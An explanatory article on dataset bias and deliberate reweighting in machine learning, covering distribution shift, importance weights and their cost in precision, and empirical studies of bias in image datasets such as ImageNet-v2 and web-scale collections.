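# Dataset bias and deliberate reweighting: what training data that differ from reality cost, and when to overrepresent rare cases

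## Training distribution, deployment distribution and reweighting: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The training distribution is the mix of examples in that collection, including how often each kind appears. In a collection of X-rays, for instance, some show healthy lungs and some show pneumonia, and most may come from two or three hospitals. The deployment distribution, or true distribution, is the mix of cases the model is used on. The two rarely match, because people collect data where doing so is cheap, legal and convenient. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it should represent. The term does not imply prejudice here, and a shortage of photographs taken in the rain also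 counts as dataset bias.

Developers sometimes deliberately make training data differ more from deployment data. A team that builds self-driving cars may train on far more near-collisions than any driver encounters. Reweighting means making some examples count more in training than their frequency implies. It can improve a model on rare cases and make it worse on common ones, and a little probability theory is enough to work out when each happens.

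### Average risk, and how a mix can change

Write x for an input, y for the right answer and f for the model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad an output is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average risk of f under a distribution P is its expected loss over that distribution:

R(f, P) = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) over examples from P

R(f, D) is the average loss of a model f on inputs drawn from a distribution D, so each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency in D. Standard training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, which approximately minimises R(f, P), where P is the training distribution. Users get an average loss of R(f, Q), where Q is the deployment distribution, but standard training doesn't take Q into account.

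*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) points out that if P and Q could differ in any way, we could learn nothing about Q from examples drawn from P. Researchers therefore assume that something stays fixed between the two, and the kinds of shift differ in what is assumed to stay fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each input occurs, while the right answer for each input stays the same. Statisticians call an input variable a covariate. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a model trained on data from one hospital is used at another with older patients, provided that patients with identical records have the same risks at both.

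Under label shift, the classes change in frequency, but cases within each class look the same as before. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms. The probability that a patient with given symptoms has flu therefore changes. Suppose that 90% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 9% of other patients. If one patient in a hundred has flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is about 9%. If one in ten has flu, that probability rises to about 53%.

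Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a change in group proportions. A group, or subpopulation, is a part of the data that shares a stated condition, such as night driving or one language. The distribution of inputs and answers within each group stays the same, and only the groups' shares of the data change. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the classes. A change in group shares is also a covariate shift if the input reveals the group, or if the group makes no difference to the answer once the input is known. Otherwise, the right answer for a given input can also change.

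*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds spurious correlation to the list, where a cue goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably in deployment. This problem also often depends on group shares, because the examples that break the pattern form a small group of their own.

For groups the arithmetic is short. Let p(g) be the share of group g in training, q(g) its share in deployment and r(g) the model's average risk within the group. Then R(f, P) is the sum of p(g)·r(g) over all groups, R(f, Q) is the sum of q(g)·r(g), and

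R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = sum over groups of [q(g) − p(g)] · r(g)

A pedestrian detector might err on 2% of daytime images and 12% of night images. If 90% of the data are daytime images, its average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. In a fleet that drives at night 40% of the time, its average error is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%. The formula gives the same difference, −0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 3 percentage points. The average error doubles even though the detector's error rates by day and by night have not changed.

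The changes in the groups' shares always add up to zero, so if a model has the same risk in every group, changing the shares doesn't change its overall risk. The more the risk differs between groups, the more a change in shares can raise the overall risk.

All this holds for a fixed model, but the training mix also shapes the model. A group with a small share of the training data often has a high risk for that reason. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested TabPFN on simulated data with two large groups (45% of the training rows each) and two small ones (5% each). TabPFN is a pretrained model that makes predictions for a row of a table by attending to labelled example rows. On a test set with all four groups in equal numbers, accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups, but worst-group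 accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model did worst, was about 31%. The attention weights may explain this gap. For a typical row from a large group, 97% of the attention went to examples from the same group, compared with 23% for a typical row from a small group. The model therefore based its predictions for small groups mostly on examples from other groups.

### Importance weights

Suppose a developer has examples from P but wants to know, or to minimise, the risk under Q. With p(x) and q(x) for the frequency of input x under each, and the same right answers under both, one multiplies and divides by p(x):

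sum of q(x)·ℓ(x) = sum of p(x)·[q(x)/p(x)]·ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the model's expected loss at x. The left side is the risk under Q. The right side is the average over P of the loss multiplied by the importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For groups, the weight is q(g)/p(g). In the driving example, a daytime image gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and a night image gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted error on the old data is then 6%, which equals the risk under Q.

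For any fixed model, then, the weighted average loss on training data is an unbiased estimate of its risk in deployment, provided that every input that occurs under Q also occurs under P. Otherwise the weight would require division by zero. Reweighting cannot make up for cases missing from the training data. Where the shift concerns individual inputs rather than named groups, the developer also has to estimate q(x)/p(x), usually from a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, and errors in that estimate carry over into training.

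There are several ways to apply weights. Loss weighting multiplies each example's loss by its weight, oversampling shows rare examples more often, and subsampling drops some common ones. Suppose a dataset has 990 common and 10 rare examples, and the two groups should have equal influence. Loss weighting would give each rare example 99 times the weight of a common one. Oversampling would include each rare example 99 times, for a training set of 1,980 items. Subsampling would keep only 10 of the common examples, for a training set of 20.

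All three methods are meant to produce the same mix, but they affect training differently. Neural networks learn in small steps from small batches of examples. With loss weighting, a rare example appears in few batches, but when it does appear it can make the step up to 99 times as large. Oversampling spreads the same effect over many steps of ordinary size, but repeating examples adds no information, and a flexible model can memorise the ten rare ones. Subsampling reduces the computation needed for training but discards 980 usable examples.

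### When weights change the result

The effect of weights depends above all on what the model is able to express. Suppose that 99% of cases need the answer 0 and 1% need the answer 1, and that the model is so crude that it can output only one number m, the same for every case. With squared loss the average risk is

0.99·m² + 0.01·(1 − m)²

which is smallest at m = 0.01. The loss is then 0.0001 on a common case and 0.98 on a rare one. The average is about 0.01, which looks excellent, and the model is useless on every rare case it meets.

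If we give each rare case 99 times the weight of a common one, both kinds have equal influence. The best m moves to 0.5, and the loss is 0.25 on common and rare cases alike, which is a large improvement for the rare cases. But at the true frequencies the average loss rises about 25-fold, from about 0.01 to 0.25, because the model has only one adjustable number and the weights moved it away from the value that fits the common 99%.

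If the model gets one more input that marks the condition, the conflict disappears. It can output 0 for common cases and 1 for rare ones, with no loss on either. Any positive weights lead to the same solution, so reweighting does no harm, but it also doesn't help, at least once there are enough examples of both kinds.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) worked out the general rule for weighting training examples under covariate shift. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and answers, as when one fits a straight line to a curve. For large samples, the best weights for a misspecified model are the importance weights q(x)/p(x), which make the line fit the part of the curve where the deployment inputs lie. If the model is correctly specified, equal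 weights are best, which is ordinary unweighted fitting. For moderate samples, the best choice lies somewhere between, and Shimodaira selected it with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss from the available data.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains the second half of the rule as follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. At each input x, the expected loss of any parameter setting exceeds that of the true setting by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true setting is therefore at least as good as any other at every x, so it is also at least as good on any weighted average over the inputs.

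Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) strengthened this result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Shimodaira had compared unweighted fitting only with weighted fits, in the limit of infinite data. Ge and colleagues proved that for a broad class of correctly specified parametric models and large enough samples, no method improves on unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They proved the corresponding result for the weighted fit in certain misspecified cases.

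The training mix matters even when the model is correct. The error in the theorem grows with a quantity that compares how much predictions on the deployment inputs depend on each parameter with how much can be learned about that parameter from the training inputs. For a line through the origin, this quantity is the ratio of the average x² in deployment to the average x² in training. If the ratio is 4, the excess error is 4 times what it would be without the shift. Reweighting the existing examples does not fix this, but collecting different ones would. The two methods are easy to confuse because people call both "more weight on rare cases".

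Ge and colleagues argue that the correct-model result applies in practice because modern models are so large that they are approximately well specified. This is only partly convincing. A network that could represent the truth may still fail to learn it from ten rare examples, and their review of earlier work includes a setting with more flexible, nonparametric models in which unweighted fitting is provably worse. The review also describes large linear models in which weights stop having any effect once the model fits every training example exactly, a problem that also occurs with deep networks.

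The theorem's title also restricts it to covariate shift. Under label shift, the correct probabilities change, as in the flu example, so a model that is exactly right for the old mix is wrong for the new one and needs a correction. Likewise, a developer who reweights the classes when their true frequencies have not changed will get distorted probabilities.

### The price in precision

Even correct weights make the result noisier, because a few examples carry much of the total weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same statistical precision. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

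For 990 examples of weight 1 and 10 of weight 99, the weights sum to 1,980 and their squares to 99,000. The effective sample size is 1,980² / 99,000, or about 40, compared with 1,000 actual examples. Adding more common examples would hardly help. Even with a million of them, and the weights adjusted to keep the balance equal, the effective sample size would still be about 40, because the ten rare examples would still carry half the total weight. One additional rare example would raise it by almost 4.

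Intermediate weights are also possible, and the one-number model shows the effect of each. In the table, the rare cases' share of the total weight equals the model's best single output.

| Weight on each rare example | Rare share of total weight | Loss on a common case | Loss on a rare case | Average loss at true frequencies | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
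| 11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.018 | 550 |
| 33 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.56 | 0.068 | 147 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40 |

The effective sample size applies strictly to weighted averages and is only a rough guide for a fitted model. A model that fits the two conditions entirely separately still has 990 examples for one and 10 for the other, whatever the weights.

When full weights are too noisy and equal weights fit the model to the wrong mix, intermediate weights may do better than both. One method raises every importance weight to a power between 0, which gives unweighted training, and 1, which gives the full correction. A power of one half would turn the 99-to-1 ratio in the example into about 10 to 1 and leave an effective sample size of about 600. The best power depends on how severe the shift is, how much noise there is and how misspecified the model is. The developer knows none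 of these, so Zhang and colleagues fit the model at a range of powers and average the results. If the model is misspecified and there is enough data, their average does as well as the best possible blend of the fits. If the model is correct and the penalty on variance grows with the sample, the average ends up close to the unweighted fit, in line with Shimodaira's rule.

Asiaee and Aryan treat the version for group shares. Let s be the minority's share of the total training weight, q its share in deployment, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of minority and majority examples. They show that the excess risk in deployment is at most

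A·(s − q)² + B·(s²/n₁ + (1 − s)²/n₀)

where A and B are constants. The first term is the cost of aiming at the wrong mix. The second is the cost of noise, and the expression in its brackets is 1 divided by the effective sample size: with s = 1/2, n₁ = 10 and n₀ = 990 it is 1/40. Noise is lowest when s equals the training share and mismatch is lowest when s equals q, so the value that minimises the bound lies between the two. It lies closer to the training share when the minority sample is small. It does so too when the groups pull the model in similar directions, because then there is little mismatch to correct. As both samples grow it moves to q, and full weighting becomes right in the limit.

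The proof assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) training problem, known group membership and no change within the groups. It also minimises an upper bound on the true risk, and the two may have their minimums at different points. In practice, practitioners try several values of s on held-out data.

The measured gains from partial weighting are small. In a simulation with a minority share of 10% in training and 50% in the test, Asiaee and Aryan found the lowest loss at a share of about 30%, as the theory predicts. The loss was 0.542 there, 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights, but the spread between repeated runs was around 0.04. A harder test used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person's income is above $50,000. Women made up only five of the 500 training examples but half of the test set. Full weighting, the textbook correction, reached 81.3% accuracy with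 a spread of 2.2 points, compared with 82.1% for no weighting (spread 0.6) and 82.3% for partial correction (spread 0.5). Partial correction barely beat no weighting, so the evidence against full weights on tiny groups is better than the evidence for any particular compromise.

### Corner cases and the reasons for deliberate skew

So far the target has been the deployment distribution. Developers who overrepresent rare cases often have a different target, which usually comes up when they discuss "corner cases". Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, found two uses of the term in the literature. Some engineers mean an input on which the system behaves wrongly, and others mean a rare combination of input values. Houben and colleagues adopt the first meaning and note that a corner case is not necessarily rare.

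A more exact definition combines the likelihood of error with its importance. An input is a corner case if the expected loss of the model's best output, multiplied by a relevance weight, exceeds a chosen threshold. The best output is the one with the lowest expected loss given the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and the weight depends on the task and the situation. For example, if a detector gives a 20% probability that a shape is a pedestrian and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the best output is "no pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.2. If the shape is five metres ahead and has a relevance of 10, the weighted loss is 2. If it is two hundred metres away and has a relevance of 0.1, the weighted loss is 0.02. With a threshold of 1, only the near shape is a corner case.

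This definition does not depend on frequency. In practice, most corner cases are rare because a model has had little chance to learn rare inputs, and an input stops being a corner case once the model has learned it. Because the definition relies on the model's own probabilities, it misses inputs for which the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Using it therefore requires a calibrated model, one whose predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies.

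One reason to skew the training mix, already included in the relevance weight, is that some errors do more harm than others. If missing a rare case does 99 times as much harm as an error on a common one, the developer should minimise expected harm by giving rare cases a weight of 99, though that number is hard to justify. In the one-number example, moving the output from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts expected harm from 0.97 to about 0.50. Plain average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.25, but this is no objection, because plain average loss treats all errors as equally harmful.

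A second reason to skew the data, unrelated to values, is that the model may have little left to learn from common examples. Once a model handles motorway driving in clear weather almost perfectly, another hour of it produces almost no loss and therefore barely changes the parameters, but it takes as much computing time as an hour of anything else. Liu and colleagues discuss data pruning, in which researchers drop the less informative examples and still want good performance on the original distribution. This kind of skew need not change the objective. A developer can show rare examples ten times as often and multiply their loss by one tenth, which leaves the expected loss unchanged and removes some of the noise. The developer then judges the skew by average performance on the original distribution, where a drop counts as a failure.

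A developer may also want a minimum standard for every group, such as a speech recogniser that works for each accent, including one with few speakers. The developer then minimises the risk of the worst group instead of the average risk. The risk under any mix of groups is an average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the risk of the worst group. Lowering that figure therefore limits the risk under every possible mix, even if q is unknown. Kim and colleagues trained a small part of TabPFN this way, using clustering to estimate the groups because the true ones were unknown. The attention that a typical small-group row gave to its own group rose from 23% to 56%, and for large-group rows it fell from 97% to 64%. Worst-group accuracy improved substantially and the average over groups stayed competitive, which suggests that the original model had unused capacity. The one-number model has none,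 so reducing its worst-case loss to the minimum of 0.25 increases its loss on the common cases.

These motives can lead to identical weights, so the same experimental result can be a success under one motive and a failure under another. For example, a higher average error is expected if the weights were chosen to meet a minimum standard, but it is a bad sign if they were chosen to save computing time.

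### Is the deployment distribution always the best one to train on?

Training on examples from the deployment distribution does not always give the best average performance in deployment, even when those examples are available in any reasonable number. Pérez-Guijarro proved this in December 2025 in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*. Researchers already knew that particular learning methods do better when the two distributions differ, but those methods may simply have been poor ones. The new theorem allows the best efficient method for each training distribution and shows that, in some cases, training on a different distribution still gives better results.

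The theorem is about learning Boolean functions, which take a string of n bits and return a single bit. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n and of the required accuracy. The theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved this assumption, though much of cryptography depends on it.

In rough outline, each function in the class has a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but to an efficient learner without it, the function's values on random inputs look like coin flips. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the function on only n special inputs, so that its value on the first is the first bit of the key, its value on the second is the second bit, and so on. The test distribution is uniform over all 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that trains on this distribution will almost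 never see a special input (for n = 100, the chance per example is about 8 in 10²⁹), so it does hardly better than guessing. A learner that trains only on the n special inputs learns the key from their values and can then compute the function everywhere.

The gain comes from what can be learned from the special inputs about all the others, since the special inputs make up a negligible part of the test. This is the most extreme form of the second reason for skew.

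The result depends on the limit on computing time. Without that limit, a moderate number of examples from the test distribution would be enough to identify the function, by standard sample-size theory. The example is also artificial, because somebody planted the key in a known place. A developer with ordinary data would first have to find out which inputs are so informative. Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural problems have the same property.

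## Image recognition datasets: how much accuracy is lost outside the dataset

In 2011, hardly any computer vision papers reported how a model trained on one image dataset performed on another. Researchers usually trained and tested on parts of the same collection, so the training and test distributions matched by construction. Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* measured how performance changes when they differ.

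"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" describes a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a simple classifier learned to identify which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from. Trained on 1,000 images from each, it was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as training images were added. This is partly because the datasets cover different subjects, with some holding street scenes and others single objects. But datasets also differed in how they showed the same kind of object. When the test used only cars cropped from the images of five datasets, a classifier identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

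### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The naming game shows that datasets differ, but not whether the differences do harm. To measure this, Torralba and Efros used six datasets that all contained labelled cars and people. They trained a classifier on each dataset to find images with a car, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without. They tested each classifier on all six datasets, with 50 car images and 1,000 others in each test.

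The measure was average precision. The classifier ranks the test images from most to least likely to contain a car. At each image that does contain a car, precision is the share of images up to and including that one that contain cars. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a test has three car images, ranked first, second and fifth, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is 87%. A random ranking of the actual test images would score about 5%, because about 5% of them contain cars.

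The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own datasets and 27.5% on the others, so they lost about half.

| Dataset | Its classifier on its own images | Its classifier on the other five datasets | Loss | The other five classifiers on its images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% | 29.4 |
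| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% | 34.1 |

The losses of the individual datasets are hard to compare because they also depend on how difficult the other test sets are. The PASCAL classifier lost only 7%, partly because it scored higher on ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC (39% to 44%) than on its own images. On SUN09 it scored 10.1%. The last column avoids this problem because it keeps the test images the same. On PASCAL images, the other five classifiers scored about a third less than PASCAL's own. The two overall averages are also comparable because both give each test set the same weight.

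Test difficulty also explains why some classifiers scored higher on other datasets than on their own. Of the classifiers trained to recognize people, the one from PASCAL scored 27.1% on other datasets and 20.7% on its own, and the one from ImageNet scored 33.9% and 20.7%. The ImageNet classifier did better elsewhere because of Caltech-101 and MSRC, where it scored 76.7% and 61.0%. On the other three datasets it averaged only 10.6%, about half its score on ImageNet. A model can therefore do better in deployment than in testing because the cases are easier, even if the mismatch between training data and deployment harms it.

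Torralba and Efros also measured the loss by how much an image from one dataset was worth when training a classifier for another. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe image was worth 0.26 PASCAL images, and a Caltech-101 image was worth nothing. An image from another dataset was never worth as much as one from the target dataset. Performance grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a modest improvement on the PASCAL classifier, trained on 1,250 examples, would take about 50,000 LabelMe images. They judged such datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for training algorithms to be used in the real world.

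### Where the bias comes from

Torralba and Efros suggest four sources of bias, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from the choice of images. Keyword searches, for instance, return only particular kinds of picture. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. They usually put the object in the centre, and an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Label bias arises because categories are vague, so one annotator may label as "grass" what another labels "lawn". Label bias is worse than covariate shift, because the correct label for the same image changes between datasets.

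Negative set bias is bias in the images that do not show the object. A car detector uses these images to learn what the rest of the world looks like, but any dataset contains only a tiny sample of it. To test the effect, Torralba and Efros kept each detector and its test cars the same but replaced the test images without cars with an equal number drawn from all six datasets. Average precision fell from 67.6% to 53.8% for SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% for LabelMe and from 56.3% to 47.1% for PASCAL. These detectors apparently mistook unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet's detector did slightly better, probably because its own negative examples were varied, and Caltech-101's stayed at 97.7%, probably because its cars were too easy to find. Narrow negative sets can also let a classifier recognise boats by the water around them.

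More data from the same source would not remove these biases. Torralba and Efros recommend collecting images from several sources and countries, mirroring them, and adding negative examples from other datasets. Another option is to search a large collection for negatives that existing algorithms get wrong, but they warn that this would bias the dataset against those algorithms.

They also say that it makes little sense to call a dataset unbiased without stating an observer and a task. A person and a bird in the same place see different things. Even for a stated observer, checking for bias would mean comparing the dataset with the real visual world, which would require another dataset that could be biased too. The average of 27.5% shows how large the loss can be between collections that were all meant to cover roughly the same world. It is therefore not an estimate of how a car classifier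 would do in any particular use.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The datasets of 2011 differed in purpose and style. To keep such differences as small as possible, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet by the original procedure and tested whether models would score the same on it, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes of photographs, and accuracy on its 50,000 validation images is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

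To build the test set ImageNet-v2, researchers searched the photo site Flickr with the same kinds of query as for the original ImageNet, for pictures from about the same period. Paid workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images and marked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who marked an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, so the team could estimate the selection frequencies in the old test set. For each class, they chose ten new images with a matching spread of frequencies, and they removed wrong labels by hand. The final set contains 10,000 images.

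Every model did worse on the new test images, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point.

The more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new set. Accuracy there was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% would fall to about 69%, and one at 60% to about 46%. Researchers had chosen and tuned models on the same validation images for years, which might have inflated the old scores. But the newest models had benefited from the most tuning, so one would expect such inflation to make them lose the most. The results don't exclude inflation by the same amount for all models.

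Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to the images. They built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, again checking the labels, and changed only the rule for selecting images. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they used the ten images per class that workers had marked most often. It was 3.2 points lower when they drew from images that at least 70% of workers had marked, and 11.8 points lower on the earlier set with matched frequencies. Changing how correctly labelled photographs were selected therefore shifted accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

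The ranking of the models hardly changed. The top model dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, but most stayed within a few places of where they had been. Recht and colleagues show with a simple model how this could happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s, and it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

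Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set changes μ and σ by the same amount for every classifier, so the more skilled of two classifiers always stays ahead. For example, if σ = 1 and the mean difficulty μ rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1.5 falls from 86% to 76%, while that of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%. The order stays the same, and the weaker classifier loses more accuracy, as in the experiment.

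The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. This is plausible for networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but it would fail if, say, one of them had been trained on many more night scenes. A benchmark ranking can therefore be a good guide to which classifier to choose for similar images, even when the scores are too high.

### A statistical error in the replication

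Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in how selection frequencies had been matched. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. This noise made the new test set harder, even though it was as likely to raise a measured frequency as to lower it.

Their analogy uses two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. Somebody flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand of them. These coins have the same record as those in the first pile, but on the next ten flips they will average about five heads each.

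The original ImageNet photographs correspond to the better pile, because the dataset's makers had already filtered them for quality. The new candidates came almost directly from Flickr, where lower frequencies are more common. Suppose an image from each source has a measured frequency of 75%. The Flickr image is more likely to have reached 75% by luck, so its true frequency is probably lower than the ImageNet image's. Matching images by measured frequency therefore selects new images that are, on average, less clear than the old ones.

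Engstrom and colleagues calculated the size of the effect in a simplified version of the problem. They assumed that the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. If n workers judge each image, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the selected set has ImageNet's distribution, and the rest has that of unfiltered Flickr. With α = β = 2, the share distributed like unfiltered Flickr is 29% with ten workers and 9% with 40.

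Checking the match with the same measurements could not reveal the error, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The new judgements gave 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher, probably because the second team used more reliable workers, but the old images now have the higher frequency. The original data also point to the error, because the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five judgements per image.

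They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-v2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original. This is importance weighting, with selection frequency serving as the group. Using the newly measured frequencies without correction reduced the gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. But 40 judgements still leave some noise, so a weaker form of the same error remains. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. The slope between old and new accuracy fell to 1.01, so there is no longer good evidence that better models lose less. Heavy tuning to the old test set would predict that better models lose more, but there is still no sign of that.

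The 3.6 points depend on the chosen statistical model, and some of them may also be an artefact of how people checked the images. Workers differ in how readily they mark images, which the analysis ignores. The original images had also passed two rounds of human checking, years apart, and the new ones only one. The best model still got 72.2% of the ImageNet-v2 images right, but Engstrom and colleagues corrected the explanation for the drop in accuracy. Most of it comes from images that people also find less clear, not from some unknown fragility towards new photographs.

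Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation for the gap, which is that many photographs show objects from several classes but the usual score accepts only one answer. When they scored 315 models on their top k answers for each image with k valid labels, the gap between the two test sets became much smaller. They cite an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones have more than one valid label. That difference in share can by itself lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, even if models got every multi-label image wrong and every other image right. For multiple labels to explain more of the gap than that, the new multi-label images must also be harder than the old ones, for instance because the labelled object is less prominent.

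### Telling web-scale datasets apart

Since 2011, researchers have built much larger and broader collections, partly to reduce dataset bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three of them: YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion images from a web crawl). A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

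Memorisation of the training images does not explain the network's accuracy. When Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three fake datasets, a network could memorise which image belonged where, up to a point, but was no better than chance on new images. To try to remove technical traces such as those left by image compression, they also blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and they concluded that the network was using more than such traces. But a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, far above the human average, which casts doubt on whether the task requires an understanding of content.

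Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the accuracy to image resolution. The datasets differ in typical image size, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the naming task. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC.

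This is good evidence that the networks use resolution, but it doesn't show how much of their accuracy on real photographs depends on it. Two further experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking all images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but it removed visible detail as well as traces of resizing. Networks trained only on the difference between an image and its resized copy reached 88% to 89%, but these difference images still show the outlines of objects, so they also contain information about content.

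To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou compared the datasets without training on dataset labels. DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, turned each photograph into a list of numbers that mostly reflects what the photograph shows. An algorithm then sorted the photographs into three clusters. The match between these clusters and the three datasets was 47%, much closer to chance than to 85%. The method seems to be little affected by traces of image resolution. When the researchers mixed DataComp images with artificially sharpened copies, the clusters separated the two no better than chance, while a classifier trained on the same numbers was right 77% of the time.

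But clustering finds the most prominent divisions in a collection, such as between people and landscapes, and these may not be the ones that separate the datasets, so a low match doesn't prove that the content is nearly the same. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had already tested whether the content could identify the dataset without the original pixels. A language model given only a short automatic caption of each image identified the dataset 63.8% of the time. When they used one image generator to make new pictures from these captions, so that all pictures came from the same source, a classifier still reached 58.1%. Even a bare list of the objects in each image gave about 52%.

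So resolution probably accounts for a good part of the 84.7%, but the datasets also differ clearly in content, and both teams describe similar differences. YFCC has many outdoor scenes, which fits its origin on a personal photo site. DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which may have passed ImageNet's bias on to DataComp. Generated images can inherit bias too. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset, they could identify which dataset a generated image came from 77.6% of the time.

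None of these figures measures how a model would perform in use. If every photograph in one dataset had a small mark in the corner, a network could identify them perfectly, but the mark might not affect a car detector at all. The naming game can only give an upper limit on how much a model's error rate differs between two datasets. Suppose that the two datasets are equally common, that the right answer for any given image is the same in both, and that the best possible classifier names the source with accuracy a. Then no model's error rate can differ between them by more than 2a − 1. The difference must be zero if a is 50%, but can be up to 20 points at 60% and up to 70 points at 85%. An actual network may be less accurate than the best possible classifier, so even a low score doesn't prove that a model's error rates would be similar on both datasets. A difference in resolution can also matter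 even though it has nothing to do with content, since a model may well do worse on small images.

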